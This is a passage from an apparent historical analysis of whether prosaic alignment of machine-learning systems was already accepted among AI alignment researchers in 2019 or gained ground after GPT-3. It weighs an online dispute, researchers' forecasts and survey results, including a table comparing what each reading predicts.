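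Others answered with documents from the time. One person quoted an earlier warning that methods that stop today's systems from breaking vases, but fail for very intelligent ones, could make the safety problem worse, and mentioned a 2019 list of 30 sources of AI risk in which the difficulty of specifying goals was only part of one entry. Barnett pointed out that this entry was third on the list. MIRI replied by citing one of its early papers, which said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Barnett answered that the paper had not predicted that systems that do act on them would be easy to build. He conceded that he had described researchers too broadly and that Christiano's record looked better than most.

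The dispute was about which problems people used to consider difficult, so it does not show how many of them favoured prosaic approaches. Barnett's example does show that ordinary reinforcement-learning systems were a normal subject for alignment researchers in 2019, which supports the view that prosaic work was already accepted. But the replies show that some colleagues doubted such work would help with very capable systems.

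Shah also warned that researchers who wrote for machine-learning conferences could not always give their real motives. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but rejected it because it was motivated by AGI safety and the reviewer did not believe in AGI. Some papers that look like ordinary robustness or preference research may therefore have been work on long-term alignment, and some that mention safety may have had little to do with it.

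Everyone in the discussion also had a reputation at stake, since by 2023 it was an advantage to have expected language models to matter. The people with the most to say about 2019 were those who had stayed in the field. Christiano's 2018 forecasts are the best evidence here because he wrote them before he knew the outcome, although he reported them himself. Shah's account deserves some trust because he volunteered his own mistakes and his 2019 interview is public.

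### What each reading predicts

The two readings make different predictions about what a survey would have found, so they can be compared with the answers that exist.

| Subject | If prosaic approaches were already accepted | If GPT-3 promoted a minority view | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations in 2019 of AGI from current methods | Many researchers give a substantial probability | Only a few do | Shah gave 30–40% within two decades and Gleave 10–20% with no deadline; nobody polled the field |
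| Christiano's scenarios in August 2020 | Substantial weight | Substantial weight only if opinion moved within three months | Combined mean about twice that of "Superintelligence" |
| When estimates for "Superintelligence" fell | Mostly before mid-2020 | Often after GPT-3 | 69% of respondents had lowered theirs; the organisers did not ask when |
| Effort before 2020 | Mostly on methods for machine-learning systems | Mostly on theory that assumes some other design | Little work on the largest models; no count that separates prosaic from other theory |
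| Preferred agendas in 2020 and 2021 | Long-standing researchers favour prosaic work | Recent converts and newcomers favour it | Neither survey asked |

The scenario answers slightly favour the first reading. On the second reading, many respondents would have had to change their picture of an AI catastrophe within about three months, and GPT-3 was not itself evidence for a catastrophe of the kind Christiano described. But respondents had little confidence in their estimates, which makes such a rapid change easier to believe. The fall in estimates for "Superintelligence" fits both readings, since nobody knows how much of it came before GPT-3.

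The readings also conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often mean different things by prosaic work. The evidence for early acceptance is mostly about the broad approach of taking known methods seriously as a route to AGI and designing alignment techniques, such as debate, for systems built that way. The evidence for a minority view is mostly about the narrower work of training the largest available models on human judgments. Most researchers could have thought the broad approach worthwhile by 2019 while very few did the narrower work, which had only just become possible.

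This combined account fits the documents better than either extreme, but it does not give a percentage. Gleave's 10–20% was low enough that he might reasonably have preferred other work, and he belonged to a group that studied machine-learning systems every day. If many others shared his doubts, prosaic alignment could have been well known and respected but the first choice of only a small part of the field.
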